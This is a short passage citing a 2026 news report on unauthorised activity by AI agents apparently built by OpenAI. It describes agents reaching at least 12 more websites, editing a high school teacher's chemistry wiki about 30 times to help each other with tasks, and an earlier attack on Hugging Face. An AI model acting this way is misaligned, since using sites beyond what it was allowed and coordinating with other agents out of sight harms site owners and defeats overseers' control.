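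In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers had found traces of further unauthorised activity by agents that OpenAI seems to have built. On one site, a chemistry wiki run by a high school teacher, agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July to help each other with tasks. The researchers believe these agents were a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The agreement with OpenAI had also excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.
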